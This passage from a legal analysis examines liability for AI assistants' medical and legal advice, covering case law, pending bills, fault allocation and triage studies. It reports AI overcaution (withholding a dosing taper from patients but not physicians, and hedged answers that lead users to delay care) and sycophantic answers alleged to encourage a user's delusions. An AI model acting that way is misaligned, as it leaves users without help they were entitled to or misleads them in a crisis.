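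*Tunkl* also helps people on free tiers. The hospital argued that it should at least be able to obtain releases from charity patients, but the court refused to treat them differently from paying ones. Even where a release is valid, California does not let it cover gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

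### Arbitration and people who never agreed

An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. OpenAI's 2023 terms required arbitration and barred class actions unless the user filled in an opt-out form within 30 days. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce such clauses. The arbitrator applies the same law and can award the same damages, so the clause does not by itself reduce Mara's claim. But there is no jury, the losing party has few grounds for appeal, and fewer courts get to decide the open questions about AI liability.

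Many plaintiffs never accepted any terms. Nippon Life was the user's opponent, and the Tumbler Ridge victims may never have used ChatGPT. A company cannot enforce its release or arbitration clause against such people simply because the user agreed. Courts have long protected people who were not party to a sale. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a woman was hurt when the steering failed on a car her husband had bought. The *Michigan Law Review* case note *Sales* recounts that the court held the disclaimer of implied warranty invalid and upheld the judgment for both spouses.

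Whether a user's agreement to arbitrate binds his family after his death depends on the state. In Texas, relatives who sue for wrongful death are bound by it because their claim depends on his. California courts more often treat the claim as the family's own, so the agreement is less likely to bind them. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so a 16-year-old's click to accept the terms is a poor defense against a suit by his parents.

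### Mara's $225,000 and her $240

Suppose Mara proves that a database check would have prevented her injury and that her loss is $300,000. The jury assigns her 25% of the fault for not reading the leaflet, which reduces her award by $75,000 to $225,000. The company answers that its terms limit her recovery to 12 months of fees at $20 a month, or $240.

| Claim | Hospital injury | Lost legal claim worth $300,000 |
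|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | $225,000 | Nothing |
| Negligence | $225,000, unless a release is valid | Probably nothing |
| Express warranty, cap unenforceable | $225,000 to $300,000 | Up to $300,000 |
| Express warranty, cap enforced | $240 | $240 |

A court would probably award $225,000 for the hospital injury. The cap does not apply to strict liability, is presumptively unfair under the UCC, and may fail under *Tunkl* in a negligence claim. The warranty figure is a range because some courts do not reduce warranty damages for a buyer's carelessness. Mara cannot collect twice, so she would receive the largest award she wins.

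Now suppose she was healthy but had been hurt in a car accident two years earlier. She asks how long she has to sue the driver, the assistant gives her a deadline that is a month too late, and the court dismisses her case. Her claim was for a bodily injury, but the assistant caused only the loss of her right to be paid for that injury.

She would first have to prove that she would have won against the driver and collected the money. She could claim the full $300,000 if her chance was 60%, but would usually get nothing if it was 40%. The economic loss rule would then defeat her strict liability claim and probably her negligence claim. Negligent misrepresentation could still bring her $225,000 if the jury gave her the same share of fault, but she was not asking about a business transaction, which could defeat the claim. The physician advertisement would not help, since it promised nothing about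 law, and "expert help for every part of life" is probably puffery. Even if she found a firmer promise, a court would be more willing to enforce the cap against a financial loss. She would probably recover $240 at most, and quite possibly nothing.

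## Dividing liability among developer, deployer, professional and user

Mara bought her subscription from the company that trained the model, so she had one obvious defendant. She might instead have asked her question in a health app whose owner, the deployer, pays the developer for access to the model and instructs the model to answer as a friendly doctor. If the model then falsely told her the two medicines were safe together, the developer would say it supplied only a general-purpose model, and the deployer would say the false statement came from that model.

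*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that a person injured by a product can sue any company in its supply chain. The deployer will find it hard to escape liability by blaming its supplier. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. Section 14 of the Restatement (Third) goes further and treats a business as the manufacturer if it sells someone else's product as its own.

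Sometimes a user writes the doctor persona. On Character.AI, anyone can create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, and then share it. An amateur who does this for free is not in the business of selling products, so strict liability would not apply to him. He could be negligent if he should have expected sick people to trust his invented doctor, but he probably can't pay much. His fault may still reduce what the injured person recovers from others. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), Florida's supreme court let juries assign a share of fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit, and the plaintiff cannot collect that share from the defendants.

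A licensed professional may also use the model to advise the person who is injured. A patient can sue her doctor for malpractice if he repeats the model's answer without checking it. His carelessness doesn't necessarily release the developer from liability, because a developer can foresee that busy doctors will trust a confidently worded answer. The developer would have a much better defense if the doctor knew the answer was wrong and used it anyway.

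### The component-supplier rule

Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), which The Florida Bar reprints, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part was itself defective and that defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* points out that the rule covers raw materials as well as manufactured parts.

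The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) and referred to an official comment for the section's limits. Under that comment, a supplier participates if, for example, it designs a part specifically for the finished product or helps adapt the product to the part. Neither building a part to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice about the part is enough.

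The rule protects suppliers that sell the same part to many buyers and can't study every product those buyers make. In a case that reached the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, relatives of people who died sued Fuji over a generator that contained a Fuji engine. The trial judge held that Fuji had made only the engine and had no duty to warn people about the generator.

A developer would compare its model to that engine. The comparison is weak in Mara's case because the model itself produced the false answer, which suggests the part was defective. The developer could reply that a model with a modest error rate is a sound part for an app that checks its answers, just as an engine that gives off exhaust is still sound. That reply depends heavily on what the developer told its customers about accuracy. If it advertised the model as ready to advise patients, it can hardly claim it expected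 the deployer to correct the answers.

Suppliers of raw materials have an additional defense in California. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a state appeals court ruled for a company that had supplied silicone for breast implants, partly because the implant maker was a sophisticated buyer that substantially changed the material. A health app that adds two paragraphs of instructions to a model changes it very little, so the model's developer would probably have a weaker claim to this defense.

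### Google's position in *Garcia*

Judge Conway applied the component rule to an AI model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Google did not own the Character.AI app, but the app's founders had developed the conversational model LaMDA while working at Google. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left that November to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, after Sewell Setzer's death, the company announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired the founders.

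Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier if the founders merely used similar technology Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Conway found these allegations sufficient at the pleading stage. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker did not make a company a substantial participant.

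The allegation about the model supports her conclusion better than the one about computing power. Every AI app needs computers, and a company that rents them out has not necessarily influenced the app's design.

Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that it knew. On substantial help, Conway distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected claims that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack. Those companies offered the terrorists the same service as everyone else, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. By that reasoning, a developer that sells standard access to anyone would have a stronger defense to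 an aiding-and-abetting claim than Google had.

Google denied any such role, saying it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. The settlement means no jury will decide whether that is true.

### What counts as participation

A developer does more for its business customers than an engine maker usually does. It sets the model's default behavior, publishes rules for its use, and runs the model on its own servers, so each deployer's instructions pass through the developer's systems.

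Default behavior is part of the model's design. If the model's answers about drugs are overconfident in every app, Mara can argue that the model itself was a defective component, and she doesn't need to prove participation. Her case against the developer is weaker if the model normally refers users with such questions to a pharmacist and the deployer instructed it not to. The developer might then have to explain why it let a health app turn that protection off.

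Usage rules alone should not count as participation, because they resemble technical advice about a part, and a contrary ruling would discourage developers from giving such advice. A developer does considerably more if its engineers help write the doctor persona, train a special version of the model for the app, or review and approve the app before launch.

A developer does not participate in an app's design just because it can read the deployer's instructions, but that access could support a negligence claim. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, explain that Conway found a duty of care because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A developer that sees the instruction "never send users to another professional" can control the risk by cutting off the app.

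Developers can reasonably object that many business customers want assurances that nobody will read their data, and that a duty based on access would penalize the developers that monitor most. A court could limit the duty to what the developer actually knew or what a simple automated check would have found.

### Contribution and indemnity

A jury that finds several defendants liable usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. Under **joint and several liability**, the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can seek **contribution** from the others. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart injured a customer, and the jury assigned 80% of the fault to the store and 20% to the cart's maker. The California Supreme Court held that the two should divide the loss in those proportions rather than equally.

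Settlements can change that division. In California, a defendant that settles in good faith no longer owes contribution to the others. If the deployer settles with Mara early for a modest sum, the developer may have to pay part of the deployer's share as well as its own.

Companies can also use an **indemnity** clause to agree in advance who will pay. Gabison and Xian expect developers to resist open-ended liability because they can't predict how customers will use their models. They recommend dividing the risk by contract, but only after courts and legislatures have clarified who is liable.

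In its November 2023 business terms, OpenAI agreed to cover customers only against claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property. In return, customers agreed to cover OpenAI against claims related to their own apps, their inputs, or their breaches of its rules. Under such terms, if Mara sued the company behind a health app, that company would get no help from OpenAI and might have to pay OpenAI's costs too.

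Many courts won't apply these clauses to a company's own negligence unless the wording is clear. The clauses also bind only the companies that signed them, so Mara can still collect from the developer, which must then try to recover the money from the deployer. A Texas statute works in the opposite direction. It generally requires manufacturers, including makers of component parts, to indemnify sellers against product liability suits, except for losses the seller caused.

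### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316), which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It covers the developer, the deployer and a doctor who relied on the model.

Under the statute, Mara still has to prove a defect or carelessness. Defendants keep their other defenses, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence of anyone else's fault. The developer can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the app's instructions, or that the deployer deserves most of the blame.

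### The AI LEAD Act and other bills

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal claim and divide responsibility in more detail. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could help a tenant who lost money through bad legal advice.

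A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. A change counts as substantial only if it alters the model's purpose, function or intended use and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. These limits would probably protect the deployer of Mara's health app if the developer had marketed its model to health companies, even if the app's instructions were careless. Mara might still have a state-law claim against the deployer, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

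A deployer that isn't liable on either ground could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, as long as the developer is also a party and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then seek indemnity from it. The bill would also make terms unenforceable if they waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, both in contracts with users and in developers' contracts with deployers. A liability cap of 12 months' fees would likely be challenged under this rule. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law would cover suits filed after its enactment even if the harm happened earlier.

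Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only "Introduced" on August 3, 2026, and it will lapse in January when the current Congress ends. The tracker also lists a competing bill, the RISE Act, which would give some developers conditional immunity. It focuses on professionals who use AI in their work for clients, so more of the cost of an error could fall on the doctor.

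Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats plan to introduce liability bills when they take control of Congress in January, but these are unlikely to become law while President Trump is in office, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on developers' and operators' liability, but it concerns hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending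 on its wording, such a law could displace AB 316.

### Mara and the health app

Suppose the jury assigns 45% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and, as before, 25% to Mara. The developer's share of her $300,000 loss is $135,000, the deployer's is $90,000, and Mara bears the remaining $75,000.

The developer's share would rise if its own tests had revealed frequent errors about drug interactions and it had not told its customers, or if it had helped design the doctor persona. The deployer's share would rise if it had removed a referral to a pharmacist, ignored the developer's advice to add a drug database, or kept using an old version of the model after the developer had warned it about errors. Mara's share might fall because a patient has more reason to trust an app that presents itself as a doctor.

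If the deployer files for bankruptcy, the filing will normally halt Mara's suit against it, and she will have to join its other creditors. She may get little or nothing unless the deployer had insurance. How much of the deployer's share she can collect from the developer depends on the state. The table covers a case in which the deployer pays nothing, Mara sues for negligence, and $200,000 of her loss is medical bills and lost earnings and $100,000 is pain and suffering.

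| Rule on the missing share | Example | Developer pays | Mara loses from her $225,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full award | Massachusetts | $225,000 | Nothing |
| Each defendant owes all financial losses but only its own share of pain and suffering | California | $195,000 | $30,000 |
| A defendant owes the full award only if its fault exceeds 50% | Texas | $135,000 | $90,000 |
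| Each defendant owes only its own share | Florida | $135,000 | $90,000 |

The California figure consists of $150,000 for financial losses, after the reduction for Mara's fault, and $45,000 for the developer's share of her pain and suffering. She could recover more in California with a strict liability claim. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the same chain of distribution each owe the full award for a defective product, so the developer would pay $225,000.

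In Texas, if the jury shifted the percentages slightly, to 51% for the developer and 24% for the deployer, the developer would owe the full $225,000 instead of $135,000. Its lawyers would therefore have a strong reason to emphasize the deployer's mistakes, even though the deployer can't pay.

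## What liability would change in the assistant's answers

A developer that expects to pay for losses like Mara's has a reason to train its assistant to refuse, say less, ask more questions or send people to a doctor sooner. Each change prevents some injuries and may cause others, so the developer's choice will depend partly on which injuries courts make it pay for. Design-defect law affects that choice most directly, because the plaintiff has to argue that the assistant should have behaved differently.

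### The two tests for a design defect

The **consumer-expectations test** judges a product against the safety an ordinary user would expect, and jurors can often apply it from their own experience. For example, ordinary drivers know that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a traffic light. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver broke her ankles when a collision pushed a wheel into the floor of her car. The California Supreme Court held that the test did not suit her case, because ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash.

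A jury could judge some of an assistant's failures by what ordinary people expect, but others would be harder to judge that way. Jurors don't need an engineer's testimony to decide whether people expect an assistant to praise a sick man for avoiding the hospital. Few people have a definite expectation about how often it should catch a dangerous drug combination, though an advertisement comparing it with a physician could give them one.

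The **risk-utility test** weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. A California jury applying it considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. Under the official commentary to the Restatement (Third), the alternative design that a plaintiff must identify does not qualify if it would have prevented her injury but created other dangers just as great. This condition matters for assistants because a more cautious answer can also hurt people.

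Winters, the Florida pastor, relies on both tests in Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI*. His lawyers say consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions" during a mental health crisis. That argument fits his case poorly, because he had blood clots in his lungs. Their risk-utility argument fits better. Like the Raines, they point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material, and they say it should have ended conversations in medical crises the same way. OpenAI can answer that software recognizes a song lyric far more easily than a blood clot that a user describes as tenderness in his groin.

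### Trained behavior as the alternative design

The alternative design for an assistant can be a different way of answering, just as a saw's might be a better guard. Developers shape how an assistant answers by rewarding some kinds of answers during training and by giving the model standing instructions. A plaintiff's expert would need access to the model itself to retrain it, but can often test a new instruction without that access.

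Even an instruction can measurably change a model's answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, instructed models to use a clinician's approach to triage, considering how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone should see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90% of 60 cases, compared with 74% to 87% without it on the same patient messages, depending on the required answer format. The 90% figure comes from a single run, so a court should treat it as a sign that the change is feasible, not as a reliable measure of its effect.

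*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots on simulated patients who described an emergency and then played it down without adding new facts. A chatbot deployed in Kenya at first kept to its emergency advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After revisions, versions built on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, a medical model, did so in all nine.

A plaintiff could use results like these to show that a safer behavior was available. But a chatbot that never withdraws emergency advice will also send some healthy people to the hospital, so her expert should test the proposed behavior on ordinary complaints as well as emergencies.

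### Seven ways to answer

The table compares seven behaviors a developer could choose. An assistant might combine some of them, for example by asking the user a question, giving an answer and adding a warning in the same conversation.

| Behavior | Claim it makes less likely | Claim it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Injury from a false answer | Breach of a promise to answer health questions |
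| Giving general information only | Unlicensed practice | Negligence, if the user takes it as reassurance |
| Answering fully with specific cautions | Inadequate warning | Injury from any false answer that remains |
| Asking follow-up questions | Negligence in overlooking a missing fact | Negligence in ignoring the user's reply |
| Urging emergency care | Injury from delayed treatment | Few claims, mostly over the cost of a needless visit |
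| Denying any license or humanity | Deception about who is giving the advice | Almost none |
| Resisting flattery in long chats | Encouraging dependence or dangerous choices | Negligence in dismissing a user who was right |

Refusing to answer is usually the safest choice in tort, because American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. But Mara's company advertised an assistant that answers health questions, so a blanket refusal would disappoint every subscriber who had relied on that claim. Winters is asking a court to require "hard-coded refusals" on diagnosis and treatment. Depending on its wording, that order might also have blocked the October 2024 answer that told him to see a healthcare provider.

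**General information** lets a developer argue that it never treated anyone, which is reasonable if the answer reads like a leaflet. But a user who asked about herself will naturally apply the answer to her own case. If the assistant lists five harmless causes of a headache before a dangerous one, she may conclude that hers is harmless.

**A full answer with specific cautions** gives the user the most help, but it leaves the developer exposed to liability whenever the answer is wrong. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when a caution is needed. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underrated an emergency.

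**Follow-up questions** make sense when the user has said too little. *CARE-Bench* (2026) suggests that the best first response to a vague symptom may be a targeted question with brief safety advice. A reply that mentions weakness on one side of the body would call for emergency care, whereas one that mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery might not. But questioning looks more like a medical examination, which is a legal drawback, and it creates a record of what the user disclosed. A developer whose assistant asks about chest pain and then ignores the reply may be worse off than one whose assistant never asked.

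**Urging emergency care** is attractive to a company that worries only about lawsuits. Someone who goes to the hospital unnecessarily loses time and money, but the economic loss rule will usually defeat her tort claim. A missed heart attack can cost the company millions. Liability therefore encourages too many referrals, which cost patients and insurers money and add to hospital crowding. Users may also learn to ignore the advice.

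An assistant can easily say that it isn't licensed or human, and doing so would remove the basis for a claim like Pennsylvania's over Emilie, a chatbot presented as a psychiatrist. This disclosure doesn't make a wrong answer about medicines any safer, because a user can know she is talking to software and still believe what it tells her.

**Reducing flattery** would address the allegations in *Winters* and *Raine* more directly than another disclaimer. Tech Justice Law quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had moved toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. Correcting this carries some risk, because the assistant may contradict a patient who is right that her doctor missed something, and a suicidal user may leave a conversation that feels like an argument. The developer should train the assistant to change its advice when the user supplies new facts, but not merely because she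 wants a different answer.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The best-known test of emergency advice, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 responses.

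Three physicians decided how urgent each case was, on a four-step scale from staying home to going to the emergency department immediately. In cases with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It was right in 93% of cases that needed a doctor within weeks, but it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (65%), although it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

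A plaintiff could not fairly tell a jury that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The 52% figure comes from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the system's 128 responses underrated the urgency.

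The results on suicide may be more useful to a plaintiff. ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing users to a crisis line. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal laboratory results, which did not make him any safer. This is strong evidence of a feasible alternative, because the safeguard already existed and worked in one version of the same case.

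OpenAI objected that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, while the researchers asked for a single recommendation. The company also said that the product was available to a limited number of people and that it was still working on the product's safety, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

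Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave OpenAI's objection some support when they ran the same 60 vignettes through six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they did not test ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original exam-style prompt, which required a letter from A to D and prohibited questions. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models answer in prose. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer those messages with a single letter.

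The prose answers were less alarming than the 50% makes them sound. Every answer counted as an error still received the second-highest urgency rating, for care within 24 to 48 hours, and the researchers describe the advice as being to get care the same day. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of the prose answers made emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as blood sugar. A physician rated 20 of a sample of 23 answers safe, and disagreed with the original study that the asthma case required the emergency department.

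In court, the exact conversation would matter more than any of these percentages. The advice "get seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" is much easier to defend than the letter C. The dispute over asthma also helps the developer, because a jury may hesitate to call an answer defective if competent doctors would give it.

But OpenAI's point about longer conversations doesn't always favor the company. A longer conversation lets the patient supply a missing fact, but it also lets the patient talk the assistant out of good advice, as happened in *SIM-UT*. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar weakness within a single message. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses when friends or relatives had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Winters cites their study in his complaint, but his own months of conversation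 with GPT-4o would be far better evidence of what happened to him.

### The argument about "defensive AI"

Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes order unnecessary tests, a practice called defensive medicine. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras argues that AI companies respond to the same fear by having their models say less. In his view, this reduces suits over false statements but creates liability for withholding warnings about dangers the model could have identified.

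His example is a woman with persistent headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The assistant tells her that headaches are common and that screens cause eye strain, and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. Reassured, she does nothing while a tumor grows near her brain. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the same assistant tells him that a tumor is a leading possibility and that the patient needs a scan.

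Gringras thinks the company would find the second kind of case harder to defend. It can blame a false diagnosis on the unpredictability of language models, but a consistent difference between answers to patients and doctors looks like a policy. He also argues that the plaintiff's alternative design already exists, because the company could give patients the answer it gives doctors.

People usually overlook this kind of harm when they think about AI safety. A company that counts only false statements will record the answer the woman got as harmless, because headaches are common and screens do cause eye strain. Gringras tried to measure whether assistants actually give such answers.

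### What IatroBench found

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) put 60 medical scenarios ten times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, which produced 3,600 responses. It scored each response from 0 to 3 for harm from what it said and from 0 to 4 for harm from what it left out. Forty-four of the scenarios formed 22 pairs, with one version written as a patient's question and the other as a physician's.

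In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and he has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded responses to the patient, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, but it gave one in all five responses to a psychiatrist.

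Claude Opus also graded 785 responses, including its own, against a detailed checklist. On average across five models, answers to laypeople scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than answers to physicians. Gringras excluded GPT-5.2 because it returned no text for a third of the physicians' questions, nearly always after reaching the length limit.

On the checklist, the gap between laypeople and physicians was larger for actions likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a dosing schedule. For those actions, the models covered 69% of what laypeople needed and 82% of what physicians needed, compared with 71% and 73% for other actions.

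The size of the gap depended heavily on the grader. With Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the tested models, the gap was 0.22 points, mostly because of Llama 4, which did badly with both kinds of user. Claude Opus's gap was 0.65 when it graded itself but only 0.06 when Gemini graded it. With two other AI graders, the average gaps were smaller and could be due to chance.

Gringras also chose scenarios in which caution and good care conflict, so his results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users miss important information. The paired questions differed in wording and some clinical details as well as in who was asking. The data did not support his prediction that models with more safety training would show larger gaps. The study gives a plaintiff some evidence that models answer laypeople less fully, but it doesn't establish that safety training or fear of lawsuits is the cause. *Defensive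 AI* calls the pattern "deterministic", which is a much stronger claim than these results support.

### Whether partial reassurance is an undertaking

The alprazolam case is a weak example of the legal wrong that Gringras describes, because Claude Opus did not falsely reassure the patient. It warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous, listed signs of an emergency and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. Two physicians who graded a later refusal of the same request found no harmful omission, using a rubric that gave credit for any workable next step.

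The woman with headaches has a better claim. Gringras relies on section 323 of the Restatement (Second), the rule on people who start to help someone. He compares her to the customer in *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), who fell ill in a department store. The staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she went six hours without medical care and died. The store had no duty to treat her, but moving her kept her from people who might have called an ambulance. He argues that an assistant's reassurance similarly removes the worry that would have sent a user to a doctor.

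He expects the objection that this would make every encyclopedia liable for what it omits. He answers that liability extends only as far as the help a company actually gave. A search engine returns links, whereas an assistant writes several paragraphs about "your" symptoms. That distinction seems workable, and it would also separate a personal assessment from an outright refusal.

A defendant would say that it offered general information, told the woman to see a doctor if her symptoms continued, and never undertook to make a diagnosis. It would also deny that it "withheld" anything, since a model may produce the word "tumor" when a doctor asks a precise question but not when a patient asks a vague one, without anybody having decided to hide it. To rebut this, the plaintiff would need to rerun both questions with the same clinical facts and find training instructions that explain the difference.

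The defendant could add that laypeople and doctors sometimes need different answers. A psychiatrist can examine the patient and adjust a dosing schedule, while a patient alone may follow a bad one exactly. Even according to the model answer in Gringras's benchmark, ten days is too short to stop alprazolam safely. This argument is persuasive for a dosing schedule but not for the headaches, because a patient needs no medical skill to act on advice to get a scan.

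The hardest element for the plaintiff to prove may be that the assistant left her worse off. The customer in *Zelenko* was out of other people's sight, whereas a chatbot user can still notice her symptoms, talk to her family and phone for help. Gringras cites a randomized trial in which people who used language models for medical advice did no better than a control group, but that does not show that the models left them worse off.

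Partial reassurance should therefore count as an undertaking when the assistant assesses the user's own symptoms and gives her a reason not to seek care, but not when it refuses and refers her elsewhere. This omission theory matters most when every sentence in the answer was true. Many of the strongest cases won't need it because the user can challenge a statement as false, as Winters can with ChatGPT's alleged statement that the tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous".

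### When hedging pays the company and costs everyone else

Suppose an assistant gives 50 harmful wrong answers a year, each causing a loss of $300,000, or $15 million in all. The developer can spend $5 million to make the assistant's answers vaguer and more cautious. This hedging policy prevents half of the harmful wrong answers, which saves $7.5 million. It also leads 30 people to delay care they needed, each losing $300,000 on average, or $9 million in all.

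The table, in which all the figures are invented, adds a third option, a $10 million system that checks answers against reliable sources. The system prevents 40 of the 50 wrong answers without delaying anyone's care.

| Yearly cost | No change | Hedging | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the policy | $0 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Harm from wrong answers | $15 million | $7.5 million | $3 million |
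| Harm from delayed care | $0 | $9 million | $0 |
| Company's cost if liable only for wrong statements | $15 million | $12.5 million | $13 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $15 million | $21.5 million | $13 million |

A company that pays only for wrong statements saves $2.5 million by hedging, but hedging raises total costs by $6.5 million. The company would also choose hedging over checking answers because hedging costs it $500,000 less, even though checking would make total costs $8.5 million lower. If the company also had to pay for delayed care, its costs would match the bottom row and it would choose to check answers.

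Hedging saves $2.5 million before subtracting the losses from delayed care. At $300,000 per person, it is worthwhile overall if it leads eight or fewer people to delay care. A developer can't know whether hedging is worthwhile unless it measures what users do after a cautious answer.

Whether the company would make its assistant hedge also depends on how many injured people sue. If only one in five recovered anything, hedging would save the company $1.5 million in damages, so the company would not spend $5 million on it. But a developer can make a model more cautious with a few sentences of instructions, which cost almost nothing and could pay for themselves even if lawsuits were rare.

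This comparison of costs resembles the negligence test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the seriousness of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

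Under the Learned Hand test, the company is not careless if it declines to hedge, because hedging would impose a $14 million burden to prevent $7.5 million in expected harm. That burden includes $9 million in harm from delayed care, since the burden of a precaution includes any new harm it causes. If only the other $5 million were counted, the test would seem to require hedging.

Under the same test, a company that does hedge may be careless. Dropping the hedging policy would bring back $7.5 million in harm from wrong answers but save the $5 million the policy costs, for a net burden of $2.5 million. It would also prevent $9 million in harm from delayed care, so the company should drop the policy under the test, though an injured user would still have to show that the company owed her a duty. Checking answers also passes the test, since it costs $10 million and prevents $12 million in harm.

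Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and judges don't usually give juries the formula, but it is still a useful guide to what each side should try to prove. A user who got a false answer would look for evidence that a check was cheap and effective, and one who got a vague answer would look for evidence that the company knew people were delaying care.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) urges courts to consider the design incentives their rulings create. It opposes both broad immunity and broad liability, and argues for encouraging targeted investment in methods that make models more trustworthy. In this example, a rule that rewards checking would serve that aim better than one that penalizes every false sentence.

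A company that does these calculations should expect a plaintiff to obtain them in discovery. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, relying partly on evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of safety improvements against deaths and injuries. Gringras expects plaintiffs to make the same comparison if a developer knowingly leaves users uninformed. Companies are supposed to weigh costs under Hand's test, so the calculation alone should not prove bad faith. But a company would have much more trouble explaining to a jury why it counted only the lawsuits it would avoid and left out the 30 people who delayed care.

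## What liability would change in marketing, testing and safeguards

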